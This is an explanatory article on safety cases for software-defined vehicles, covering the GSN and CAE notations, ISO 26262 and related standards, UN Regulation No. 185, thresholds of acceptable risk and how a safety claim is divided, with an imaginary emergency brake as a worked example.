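# Safety cases for software-defined vehicles: what must be argued and evidenced before release, and after each update

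## What is a software-defined vehicle, and what is a safety case?

A software-defined vehicle is a road vehicle whose functions come mainly from software that the manufacturer can change after sale. Some of these functions, such as braking and steering assistance, are critical to safety. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for aircraft, ships, railways and medical equipment as well as for cars. Safety cases are harder to write for software-defined vehicles because updates keep changing the system that the argument describes.

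### From many small computers to a few large ones

Carmakers used to add a function by adding an electronic control unit, a small computer with one job, such as running the engine or the anti-lock brakes. Each unit's software was tied to its hardware. According to *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou, 2026), the most advanced cars may carry over 100 of these units, and the complex wiring between them makes a car hard to alter after it is sold.

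Manufacturers first grouped electronic control units by function, with one controller for the powertrain, for example, and another for driver assistance. Newer designs group them by location. A zonal controller serves the sensors and motors in its part of the car, and a powerful central computer runs the functions. Besides saving wire, this removes a bottleneck, as *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) points out. In the older layout, traffic between groups of units had to pass through a central gateway, which made updates less efficient.

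Once a function is a program on a central computer, the manufacturer can sell, repair or alter it through an over-the-air update, a software change delivered wirelessly. Liotou and colleagues found no single accepted definition of a software-defined vehicle, and their own requires every software component in the vehicle to accept over-the-air updates. For safety, the wireless link matters less than the change itself, because software that a dealer installs in a workshop can alter the brakes just as much.

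In June 2025, for example, Volvo recalled certain electric and plug-in hybrid cars after a software update. It told the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that drivers could lose their brakes after coasting downhill for at least 1 minute and 40 seconds in a mode that slows the car through the electric motor. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025), traces the fault to version 3.5.14 of the brake software, which Volvo had released that April. Dealers had installed it, CBT News reported, and one of its improvements was a brake pedal that felt "less stiff". The recall covered nine models, with some production dates going back to 2021, so the update made some cars dangerous after they had braked properly for years. Volvo fixed the fault with another update and told dealers to treat any car with version 3.6.4 or later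 as repaired. By NHTSA's count, about 1,000 of the 11,469 recalled cars still lacked the fix on July 15, so whether a Volvo was safe to drive could depend on its software version, even among cars of the same model and year.

Tesla had a similar case in 2021, this time with an over-the-air update. On Saturday, October 23, it released firmware that broke communication between two chips when a car woke from a standby mode. The neural networks that interpret the camera video then ran less consistently and misjudged the speed of other vehicles, and some cars braked for no reason. Customers began reporting the problem the next morning. Within hours, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), Tesla was cancelling pending installations and either switching off emergency braking in affected cars or returning them to older software. On Monday it began sending out a corrected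 version. Tesla knew of no crashes. It identified the 11,728 recalled cars from their firmware records.

A statement such as "this model has safe brakes" is therefore incomplete until it names a software version. Brake software defects still occur. In November 2026, Stellantis recalled more than 80,000 pickups over a software defect in the anti-lock brakes (Gunn, *83,000 Ram pickup trucks recalled for after problems with brake software*, 2026). Andreas Schmid of the parts supplier ZF says that safety engineers' methods were developed for separate control units with fixed functions, and that shared hardware and frequent updates now strain those methods (SaRS, *The Challenge of Functional Safety in Software-Defined Vehicle (SdV) Architectures*, 2025, a summary of his talk).

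### Claim, argument and evidence

An assurance case is an argument of this kind about any property of a system, such as security. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from a British club of safety engineers called SCSC, requires the argument to be "reasoned and compelling", to rest on evidence, and to show that the system will do what its makers intend for a stated use in a stated environment. A safety case is an assurance case for the claim that a system is acceptably safe.

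A safety case has three parts. The claim is what the manufacturer asserts. The evidence is the documents and results that support it. The argument links the evidence to the claim, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*. People tend to forget the argument. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its cars stop within 40 metres from a given speed, and reports test stops that were all shorter. The report alone doesn't show whether the test cars had the same tyres and software version as the cars on sale, so the argument has to explain why the results apply to those cars.

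The car industry's use of safety cases comes mainly from ISO 26262, the international standard on harm from malfunctioning electronics. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), a safety case under that standard contains the list of hazards, the safety goals that address them, a record of how detailed requirements were derived from those goals, and the test results. It also needs an argument that the hazards and requirements are complete enough. The paper describes the case as showing that engineers followed each step with adequate rigour. This does not establish that the car is safe, because a team can carry out every step properly and still overlook a hazard.

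### One argument in two notations

Our example is an imaginary car with an automatic emergency brake. A camera behind the windscreen sends images to a pedestrian detector. The detector is a neural network, a program that has learned from example pictures what people in traffic look like. It runs on the car's central computer, next to other functions. If it reports someone in the car's path and the driver does not react, the computer applies the brakes. The manufacturer updates all of this software over the air, and the first version on sale is release 1.0.

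One small part of its safety case deals with a broken camera. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the early 1990s, claims are "goals" and references to evidence are "solutions". A "strategy" explains how lower goals support a higher one. The notation is a diagram, with rectangles for goals, parallelograms for strategies and circles for solutions, but an indented list can carry the same content:

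- Goal 1: The emergency brake never acts on images from a faulty camera.
  - Context: release 1.0; the catalogue of camera faults.
  - Strategy: Argument over detection of each fault and reaction to it.
    - Assumption: The catalogue contains every credible camera fault.
    - Goal 2: The software detects every fault in the catalogue before the brake can act on the image.
      - Solution: report of tests in which engineers caused each fault on purpose.
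    - Goal 3: The brake ignores the camera once the software has detected a fault.
      - Solution: results of the brake controller tests.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) needs only three kinds of element:

- Claim 1: In release 1.0, the emergency brake never acts on images from a faulty camera.
  - Argument: The brake is safe from a fault that the software detects in time and then heeds. Claims 2 and 3 cover those two steps, and they are enough as long as the catalogue contains every credible camera fault.
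    - Claim 2: The software detects every fault in the catalogue before the brake can act on the image.
      - Evidence: report of tests in which engineers caused each fault on purpose.
    - Claim 3: The brake ignores the camera once the software has detected a fault.
      - Evidence: results of the brake controller tests.

Claims, arguments and evidence in CAE correspond almost directly to goals, strategies and solutions in GSN (*Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, 2024). The notations differ mostly in what they make easy to see. GSN gives the assumption its own symbol, an oval with the letter A, while in the CAE version a reader has to find it inside the argument. The assumption matters here because if the catalogue omits a cracked lens, every test can pass and Claim 1 can still be false.

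Early CAE-style cases were usually trees, according to *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026), whereas GSN permits a graph in which one element supports several others. This is useful for a car that will receive updates because, if an update makes a test report obsolete, engineers can follow the diagram from the report to every claim it supports.

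Neither notation makes an argument true, as SCSC states explicitly about its own. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) also objects that engineers sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made. The paper builds on Assurance 2.0, a framework that extends CAE with side claims, which justify a step of reasoning, and defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt one.

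### Four ways to cause harm

The broken camera is a malfunction, meaning that a part or a line of code does not do what its designers specified. Tesla's lost connection between two chips was another malfunction. ISO 26262 covers only harm caused by malfunctions.

A car can also cause harm while everything in it works as designed. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on few pictures of people pushing wheelchairs might fail to recognise such a person at dusk, even though the camera works and the code has no bugs. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, and a second standard, ISO 21448, covers it. For a detector that has learned from examples, functional insufficiencies are likely to be a bigger concern than faults, because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like.

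Foreseeable misuse comes from the driver. For example, a driver who has seen the car brake by itself may start reading messages at the wheel. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from a British consortium that writes guidelines for vehicle software, includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in its claim about the vehicle and defines the term. The definition matters because the claim does not cover any misuse outside it.

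The last source is attack, the subject of ISO/SAE 21434. Attackers can hurt people through even an ordinary part of a car. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) uses the example of a headlamp, which could cause a severe accident if it went out at the wrong moment or dazzle other drivers if it came on. Someone who gained control of the update channel could switch off the emergency brake function in every car at once, or trigger it.

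### Rating a hazard

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. They list the ways in which a function could malfunction, place each in a driving situation, and rate the result by severity, exposure and controllability. Here is how they might rate the emergency brake for full braking on a motorway with nothing ahead:

| Factor | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (S0 to S3) | S3 | The vehicle behind hits the car at high speed, and people may die |
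| Exposure (E0 to E4) | E4 | Motorway traffic makes up more than a tenth of driving time |
| Controllability (C0 to C3) | C3 | Fewer than nine in ten drivers would manage to avoid the crash |

The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, the strictest, and sets how rigorously engineers must meet the safety requirement. ISO 26262 uses a lookup table, but adding the ratings gives the same answer if none of them is zero. A sum of ten means ASIL D, nine means C, eight means B and seven means A. Ordinary quality management is enough for sums below seven. Here 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so the requirement "the brake does not apply full force without an obstacle" is rated ASIL D.

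The rating depends heavily on the last row. A team that believes nine in ten following drivers would react in time will choose C2 and get ASIL C, which requires less work. The team may not lower the rating because of a safeguard inside the emergency brake itself, since the rating determines how good that safeguard must be. An independent limit elsewhere in the car can count. For example, if a separate brake controller cuts off any such command after a moment, the collision is milder and easier to avoid, and S2, E4 and C2 give ASIL B. The safety case has to record the reasons for these choices because the ASIL letter doesn't show them.

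The analysis covers one function at a time, although several functions may cause the same hazardous event. In February 2022, when NHTSA opened an inquiry into Teslas that braked unexpectedly, it had 314 complaints, up from 99 at the end of 2021. The complaints concerned cruise control and the Autopilot functions, and the agency treated the problem as separate from emergency braking. ASILs also apply only to malfunctions. If a detector that is working as designed classifies a shadow as a person, the car brakes just as hard, but that risk falls under ISO 21448, which does not assign ASILs.

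### From requirements to tests

ISO 26262 arranges development as a V. Engineers work down the left arm from hazards to safety goals, then to system requirements, software requirements, detailed design and, at the bottom, code. They then test up the right arm, where each level of testing checks the level of design opposite it. Tests of individual units of code check the detailed design, tests of the assembled software check its requirements, and tests of the whole car show whether it meets the safety goals. A safety case can draw most of its claims from the left arm and most of its evidence from the right.

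In the basic form of this V-model, work ends when the car goes on sale. Teams have often left the safety case to the end as well, which Chen and colleagues consider insufficient for systems that change quickly. An update sends engineers back to some point on the left arm of the V. Developers of self-driving cars have gone further, and *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo monitors for new hazards throughout the life of the product.

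### Who drives, and who approves

The emergency brake is a driver assistance system, which helps a human who is driving. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task within set conditions, called its operational design domain, which may limit it to certain roads, speeds or weather. This difference affects the hazard ratings. If the emergency brake fails to detect a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, so engineers can argue for a mild controllability rating. They can't make that argument for the same failure in an ADS, because there is no attentive driver to brake.

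Countries also differ in who decides whether a car may go on sale. Under type approval, the European system, a public authority must first approve each type of vehicle. Countries that share a set of United Nations rules recognise one another's approvals (European Commission, 2025). In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator steps in afterwards, as it did with Volvo and Tesla. For automated driving, a draft global regulation would require manufacturers to submit a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving.

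### The emergency brake's top claim

For the imaginary car, the top claim could read as follows: release 1.0 of the emergency brake is acceptably safe on public roads, by day and night and at up to 130 km/h, outside fog and heavy snow, for drivers who remain responsible for the car, allowing for reasonably foreseeable misuse. Five subclaims support it:

1. Engineers have found the hazards that matter, and a safety requirement answers each of them.
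2. Throughout the operational design domain, the pedestrian detector finds people reliably enough and rarely reports people who are not there.
3. No other software on the central computer, and no attacker, can set off the brake or disable it.
4. The complete car, with ordinary drivers at the wheel, brakes when it should and only then.
5. Before any customer's car runs a new release, the manufacturer has shown that the first four claims hold for that release.

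The top claim can be false even if all five subclaims are true. In discussing how to divide a similar claim, MISRA gives two reasons: new behaviour can emerge when the parts work together, and one party may rely on a false assumption about another's work. Suppose the team behind the detector assumes it will receive 30 camera images a second, but the team behind the central computer guarantees only 20 when the navigation is busy. The car will then brake late even if each team passes its own tests.

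## Who requires a safety case, and how safe must it show the vehicle to be?

The emergency brake's top claim contains the words "acceptably safe", which someone has to define. Governments have begun to define them for automated driving systems. A UN regulation due to enter into force in early 2027 makes a safety case a condition of approval and sets the level of safety the case must show. No such law exists for an emergency brake in a car that a person drives. Its manufacturer writes a safety case mainly because an industry standard requires one.

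### Five voluntary standards

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies. Together they cover most of what can go wrong in the emergency brake, apart from attacks. Three newer documents add to them. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the parts of a vehicle that use artificial intelligence, UL 4600 (first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL) covers the safety case itself, and ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers automated driving systems.

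| Standard | What it covers | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Harm from malfunctioning electronics and software | Hazards that arise when everything works as designed |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies and reasonably foreseeable misuse | Malfunctions and attacks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components, including their training data | The rest of the vehicle |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision | Driver assistance |
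| ISO/TS 5083 | Design, testing and monitoring of Level 3 and Level 4 systems | Driver assistance; motorcycles and mopeds |

The levels come from an industry-wide scale. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3, the lowest level that counts as an ADS, the car drives itself, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4, nobody has to take over as long as the car stays within its operational design domain.

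If the emergency brake's detector misses wheelchair users because its training images contained too few of them, ISO/PAS 8800 applies as well as ISO 21448, and the manufacturer needs an assurance argument for the detector. UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 do not apply to the brake. ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance from design through to monitoring after release, according to BSI's British edition, *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*. It exempts any system that was in operation or under development before it was published.

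UL 4600 contains long lists of topics that the manufacturer must address in the safety case, though for many of them it may instead explain why the topic does not apply. An independent assessor checks the argument. The standard does not set a number of test kilometres, so a manufacturer can choose its own tests as long as it can defend the choice. Engineers who work on driver assistance can also use the lists to look for gaps in their own safety arguments.

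All five documents are voluntary. ISO 26262 has the most force in practice, because carmakers write it into contracts with their suppliers and a court may judge a manufacturer's work against it after an accident. None of the five sets an acceptable number of deaths or injuries. ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to choose and justify an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of needless braking, so two manufacturers can follow the same standard and set different limits.

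### UN Regulation No. 185

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted the first global rules on automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

The forum adopted two texts with largely the same technical content because the countries involved belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under the 1958 Agreement, whose members, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under the 1998 Agreement, which the United States, China and Canada have joined. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes the second text as a harmonised standard that binds a country only once that country writes it into its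 own law.

Both texts apply from Level 3 upwards. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks UN documents. The page also reports that a co-chair of the drafting group, from Japan, told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in use than on fixed tests with a pass mark.

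A manufacturer must run a safety management system, the set of responsibilities and procedures it uses to control risk. The system covers development, production and use on the road, and internal and external auditors check it periodically. According to working papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it includes a safety policy with stated principles and objectives, a structure of responsibility, training plans, and channels for sharing safety information. Sandhu and colleagues add that the duties extend to suppliers and software developers. For example, the system should ensure that the teams responsible for the detector and the central computer agree on the camera's image rate before the car goes on sale.

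A vehicle's safety case has to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global text, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". The manufacturer uses the safety case to show that it has defined its safety objectives, identified and reduced the hazards, and tested the system enough for its intended use. It also has to describe the operational design domain, which is the only set of conditions under which the claims in the case hold. The description covers geographic limits, types of road and their speed limits, weather, light, and other traffic. For a robotaxi, the domain might be the streets of one city with limits up to 60 km/h, by day and night, without snow.

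The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. If the manufacturer relies on simulation, it has to show that the simulator is credible and explain its limits. The requirements are mostly qualitative. One, for example, is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The draft that Sidley analysed sets no quantitative performance limits and prescribes no particular technology. This leaves room for new designs, but it also means that how strict the regulation is depends largely on how a manufacturer fills in the details and whether an authority accepts them.

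The draft guidance on the regulation gives the example of a system that can't continue and must bring the car to a safe state, such as a stop on the hard shoulder. Under a July 2026 revision, it counts as a failure if the car does not reach that state in the way the safety case describes. The system is therefore judged partly against the manufacturer's own document, and a vague description would make failures harder to establish.

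Sandhu and colleagues report two further rules that matter for software-defined vehicles. The framework assumes that the driving software does not change its behaviour by learning as it drives, so a safety case can refer to a definite version of the software. It must also be possible to disable the system remotely and keep it off until someone authorises its return. Other duties concern reporting from cars in use and controlling updates, for which a separate UN regulation, No. 156, already exists.

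An approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation No. 185, and a designated assessor may do so under the global technical regulation, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Reviewers can ask for demonstrations, audits or extra tests. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the powers in one paragraph of the regulation would also apply to authorities in countries that receive a car approved elsewhere. The British representative answered that the paragraph covered only the authority granting the approval. A weak review in one country could therefore affect road safety in many others.

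The regulation is not yet in force. On July 30, 2026, the UN Secretary-General sent the draft to the members of the 1958 Agreement. It will be adopted and enter into force after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object, according to the notice from the United Nations (2026). That would be about January 30, 2027. Individual members can object or give notice that they will not apply it from that date. The global text needed no objection period. A vote of the forum formally establishes such a text, and each country then begins its own process, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

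Manufacturers will have to start without final guidance. The UN working party on automated vehicles has prepared a document that interprets the requirements and describes suitable evidence, and it has asked for a vote on it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The first applicants may therefore submit safety cases before authorities agree on what the requirements mean.

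The text also leaves some issues unresolved. In September 2026 Britain listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. Where the assessment provision is missing, a manufacturer has to support a claim, but the text gives no method for the authority to check it. Japan wants the working group to consider systems in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing the manoeuvre, which makes it harder to reconstruct why a car crashed. A second phase of drafting will deal with these and other points, including the safety case itself, with proposals due by January 2029.

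In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures raised the question of whose safety counts by proposing to include animals in the definition of "other road user". Experts replied that the text already lists animal behaviour among the things a system must deal with, and some asked whether cars would have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The experts postponed the matter.

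### The EU, Britain, China and the United States

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own rules for fully automated vehicles. It requires an authority to audit the manufacturer's safety management system and assess the vehicle's safety concept. Unusually, a footnote in the 2022 text suggests a number, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, as an indicative acceptance criterion. That is one death in 10 million hours, or in 500 million kilometres at an average of 50 km/h. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that this also leads to the absence of unreasonable risk. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to add Regulation No. 185 to its approval system soon.

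Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with these vehicles than without them. Manufacturers cannot yet work from the Act alone because the government still has to write the detailed regulations and guidance, as Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* explains.

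China has moved faster, publishing a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, on July 30, 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027, and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that when the UN drafts went forward in January 2026, China's representative described the country's regulation as a version of the global text with additional and more detailed provisions.

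The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving in force, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy the UN text into its regulations. One obstacle is that federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, so that manufacturers can certify their own cars against them. A requirement to argue that a car is free from unreasonable risk does not fit these criteria well, because two competent engineers could read the same safety case and disagree.

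NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead. In July 2026 it asked for comments by July 2027 on possible chapters, including one on safety cases. In Congress, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. The bill would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case for an ADS, expand NHTSA's authority, and replace the current mix of state rules with a federal framework. California's rules, for example, require companies to get permits to test driverless cars and to put them into service. In April 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed requiring applicants to submit a safety case.

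### What an ordinary car must prove instead

The imaginary car with the emergency brake falls outside all these ADS rules because a person drives it, however much of it is software. In countries that apply the UN's rules, the brake needs approval under UN Regulation No. 152, which covers automatic emergency braking. An authority or a test organisation drives the car towards another vehicle and towards a dummy pedestrian crossing the road, and checks that the car brakes enough. The manufacturer must also document how the design keeps the system safe when its electronics fail.

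These tests cover only part of the top claim from the previous section. The regulation requires the pedestrian function to work at speeds up to 60 km/h, while the claim extends to 130 km/h. The tests use a standard dummy, so a car can pass every run even if its detector misses people pushing wheelchairs at dusk. Approval shows that the brake reaches a minimum performance in set situations, but it does not require anyone to argue that those situations represent the roads customers will drive on.

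UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 22, 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed continuously under the driver's supervision. The driver remains responsible, but the manufacturer must document the system's safety for an audit, which brings the regulation closer to a safety case. It does not cover an emergency brake on its own, because the brake intervenes only for a moment. Cybersecurity has separate rules, so an authority may see evidence about the detector, the update channel and the brakes in different files, without an argument that connects them.

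In the United States, NHTSA issued a federal standard for automatic emergency braking in 2024, with pedestrian tests in daylight and in the dark. Manufacturers must also recall cars with a safety defect, and the underlying law defines safety as protection from an "unreasonable risk" of accidents, death or injury. This broad standard protects drivers mostly after the cars are on the road, as in the Volvo and Tesla recalls described earlier.

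The gap may narrow, because the UN working party plans to develop its requirements for driver assistance and emergency braking in 2027. For now, the emergency brake's manufacturer must write a complete safety case to claim conformity with ISO 26262, but an approval authority may never read most of it.

### Three thresholds for the top claim

Regulation No. 185 requires an ADS both to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Many engineers and politicians have a simpler test in mind, whether the cars crash less than average drivers do.

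ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk judged to be "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral ...". This definition is nearly circular, but it makes clear that the judgment is moral and that engineers can't derive it from test data. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to make the law more concrete. The law could list metrics and checks that a manufacturer must deliver, as the EU's footnote begins to do, or it could define "safety" and "risk" more precisely. A number is easier to check, but a definition can cover harms that a single number leaves out.

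The competent and careful driver is hypothetical, so this standard is less definite than it sounds. In May 2026 Britain proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply the concept, with allowance for national differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) reports that the proposal allows more than one approach, including comparison with a reference driver and with good driving behaviour.

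An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, shows how a reference driver works. When a car cuts in ahead on a motorway, the rule's model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If engineers applied these figures to a city street, the model driver would need about 33 metres to stop from 50 km/h. It would hit a child who ran out 20 metres ahead, so an ADS that also hit the child would meet the standard.

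Comparing behaviour can lead to the opposite verdict. A careful driver who sees parked cars outside a school may already have slowed to 30 km/h, and from that speed the same model driver stops in about 17 metres. A safety case based only on reaction times would not show that the ADS, although it reacted as fast as the reference driver, drove less carefully than a good human would have.

The comparison with average drivers avoids such puzzles by counting results. But the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. In the United States, about three in ten road deaths involve a drunk driver. A system that drives like an average American driver would cause many deaths that a sober, attentive driver would have prevented.

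Before the 2024 Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission compared three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. According to their report, some of the people they consulted thought all three were too low, and others asked how fairly a standard would distribute risk.

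### When total deaths fall but pedestrian deaths rise

In a hypothetical city, human drivers kill 100 people a year, 60 in vehicles and 40 on foot. An automated system then takes over all driving. It avoids other cars very well but recognises pedestrians poorly in the dark. The middle column shows the result, and the last column shows the result if the system drives only by day.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | ADS at all hours | ADS by day, humans at night |
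|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People in vehicles | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| Pedestrians | 40 | 50 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 80 |

With the system driving at all hours, total deaths fall by a fifth, so the system has a better record than average drivers and passes that test. It passes even though more pedestrians die, and they may never have chosen to use it. A manufacturer that applies the EU's figure of deaths per hour only to the total would also overlook the rise in pedestrian deaths.

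Whether a system passes the competent and careful driver test depends on why the pedestrians die. It fails if it hits people at night whom an attentive driver would have seen, even if it saves lives elsewhere. But if it drives as well as anyone could, and the extra deaths occur because cheap robotaxis have doubled the traffic at night, each trip can meet the standard while pedestrians as a group are worse off. The test protects people from bad driving but does little about changes in who faces the risk.

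Regulators can reach either answer when they apply the criterion of absence of unreasonable risk. One who counts total deaths may call the risk reasonable, while one who thinks pedestrians should not be put at greater risk to make passengers safer may not. According to Connected Automated Driving, the draft UN regulation aimed to minimise unreasonable risks to the people in the vehicle and to other road users. This wording gives the second regulator some support, but it sets no separate limit on the risk to each group.

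Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, object to any standard that considers only net risk. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they argue that a safe vehicle must also not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive negligently. They hold that a driver who carelessly runs someone over can't point to the accidents they avoided in other years, and that the maker of an automated driver should not be able to either. American recalls already work this way. In Tesla's 2021 recall, for example, nobody weighed the defect against any lives the rest of the software had saved.

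The best-known argument on the other side is that waiting for safer vehicles could lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND modelled American road deaths under a policy that allows automated cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers, and under policies that wait until the cars are nearly perfect. The early policy saved more lives in most of their scenarios, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands over several decades. This is a strong reason not to demand perfection, but it doesn't resolve Koopman and Widen's concern about distribution, because the model estimates total deaths and not who dies.

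Protecting every group is also statistically difficult. If four cyclists die in the city in an average year, six or more will die in about one year in five by chance alone. Under a rule that forbade any increase for any group, a system that had changed nothing would often fail, and smaller groups would produce more false alarms. A manufacturer can reduce the problem by naming the groups in advance and by comparing how well its detector recognises each of them in tests, where it can collect thousands of examples without waiting for deaths.

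Most public bodies that have considered the question have rejected total harm as the only test. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving required a "positive balance of risks" in 2017, but added that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), by an expert group that advised the European Commission, went further and said that no category of road user should face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional ones.

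Letting the system drive only by day would settle the dispute in the imaginary city. Total deaths would still be 80 and pedestrian deaths would fall to 35, so no group would be worse off. The figures are invented to come out evenly, and with some other figures, banning the system at night would lead to more deaths. But the example shows why a safety case should break its results down by group and by condition before anyone weighs pedestrians against passengers. The extra risk will often come from a particular weakness, and the manufacturer can narrow the operational design domain until it has fixed that weakness.

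The emergency brake also shifts risk from some people to others. It protects pedestrians in front of the car, but each needless stop endangers the people behind, especially motorcyclists. Here the natural comparison is with the same car without the emergency brake, since an ordinary driver is at the wheel in both cases. If the manufacturer claims only that total injuries fall, it could release a version that saves twenty pedestrians and kills ten motorcyclists. The safety case therefore needs separate limits for missed pedestrians and needless braking, and release 1.0 has to meet both.

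## How is the safety claim divided across the vehicle's life cycle?

No single test can show that release 1.0 of the emergency brake is acceptably safe, so engineers keep splitting the claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support or contradict it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues explain in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a report for Britain's defence laboratory, that a phrase like "adequately safe" is too vague for that. If a hazard fits under none of the narrower claims, the safety case will contain no evidence about it, and a reader may not notice the gap.

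### When a division is complete

A step in an argument is deductive if the narrower claims guarantee the broader one, and inductive if they only make it more plausible. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) accept inductive steps early in a project but want nearly all of them to become deductive by the end, because it is then easier to see which part of the argument a doubt applies to.

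Many steps in the argument go through a list, such as a list of components or hazards. Such a step is deductive only if the list is complete and the broader claim is true whenever it is true of each item. For example, if the brake ignores the camera after each fault in a complete catalogue, it ignores the camera after any fault, at least when faults occur one at a time. Inferring that a vehicle is safe because each part is safe does not meet the second condition. MISRA warns that engineers can build an "unsafe vehicle" from "safe parts", as in the earlier example of a detector that expects 30 images a second and gets 20.

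Bloomfield and Rushby use a claim about testing to show how to repair an inductive step. Three subclaims suggest that the testing as a whole is sound: the means of judging each test result is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software under test is the actual software. The step is inductive because something else could still have gone wrong. They repair it by adding a side claim that nothing else threatens the soundness of the testing. This side claim needs its own evidence, much like a hazard analysis. Until engineers have that evidence, a software tool can insert a side claim that reads "something missing here" as a reminder of the gap.

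*Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* takes a similar approach in its headlamp example, where the strategies that split a claim carry a "quality claim" that the split is complete.

### Five building blocks

Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds of step, which came out of a study of real safety cases. All five could appear in the case for the emergency brake:

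| Block | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague term precise | "Rarely brakes without cause" becomes a maximum number of needless stops per million kilometres |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one | "The brake is safe" becomes "the brake meets its safety requirements" |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | A claim about camera faults becomes one claim for each fault |
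| Calculation | Computes or proves a value | Stopping distance follows from speed, reaction time and braking force |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to a document or result | A track report supports "the car stopped for the dummy in every run" |

Substituting "meets its requirements" for "is safe" needs the most care, because the two are equivalent only if the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. Bloomfield and colleagues put these conditions into a side claim. They say they often omit side claims from their own outlines to save space, but that a real case would have to state and justify them.

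Evidence needs side claims too. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the blocks to the misuse of AI models for cyberattacks. There, for example, a successful test of an emergency procedure for taking a dangerous model offline counts as evidence only when combined with the claim that the test represented real conditions.

### Three phases, fifteen stages, 150 subcases

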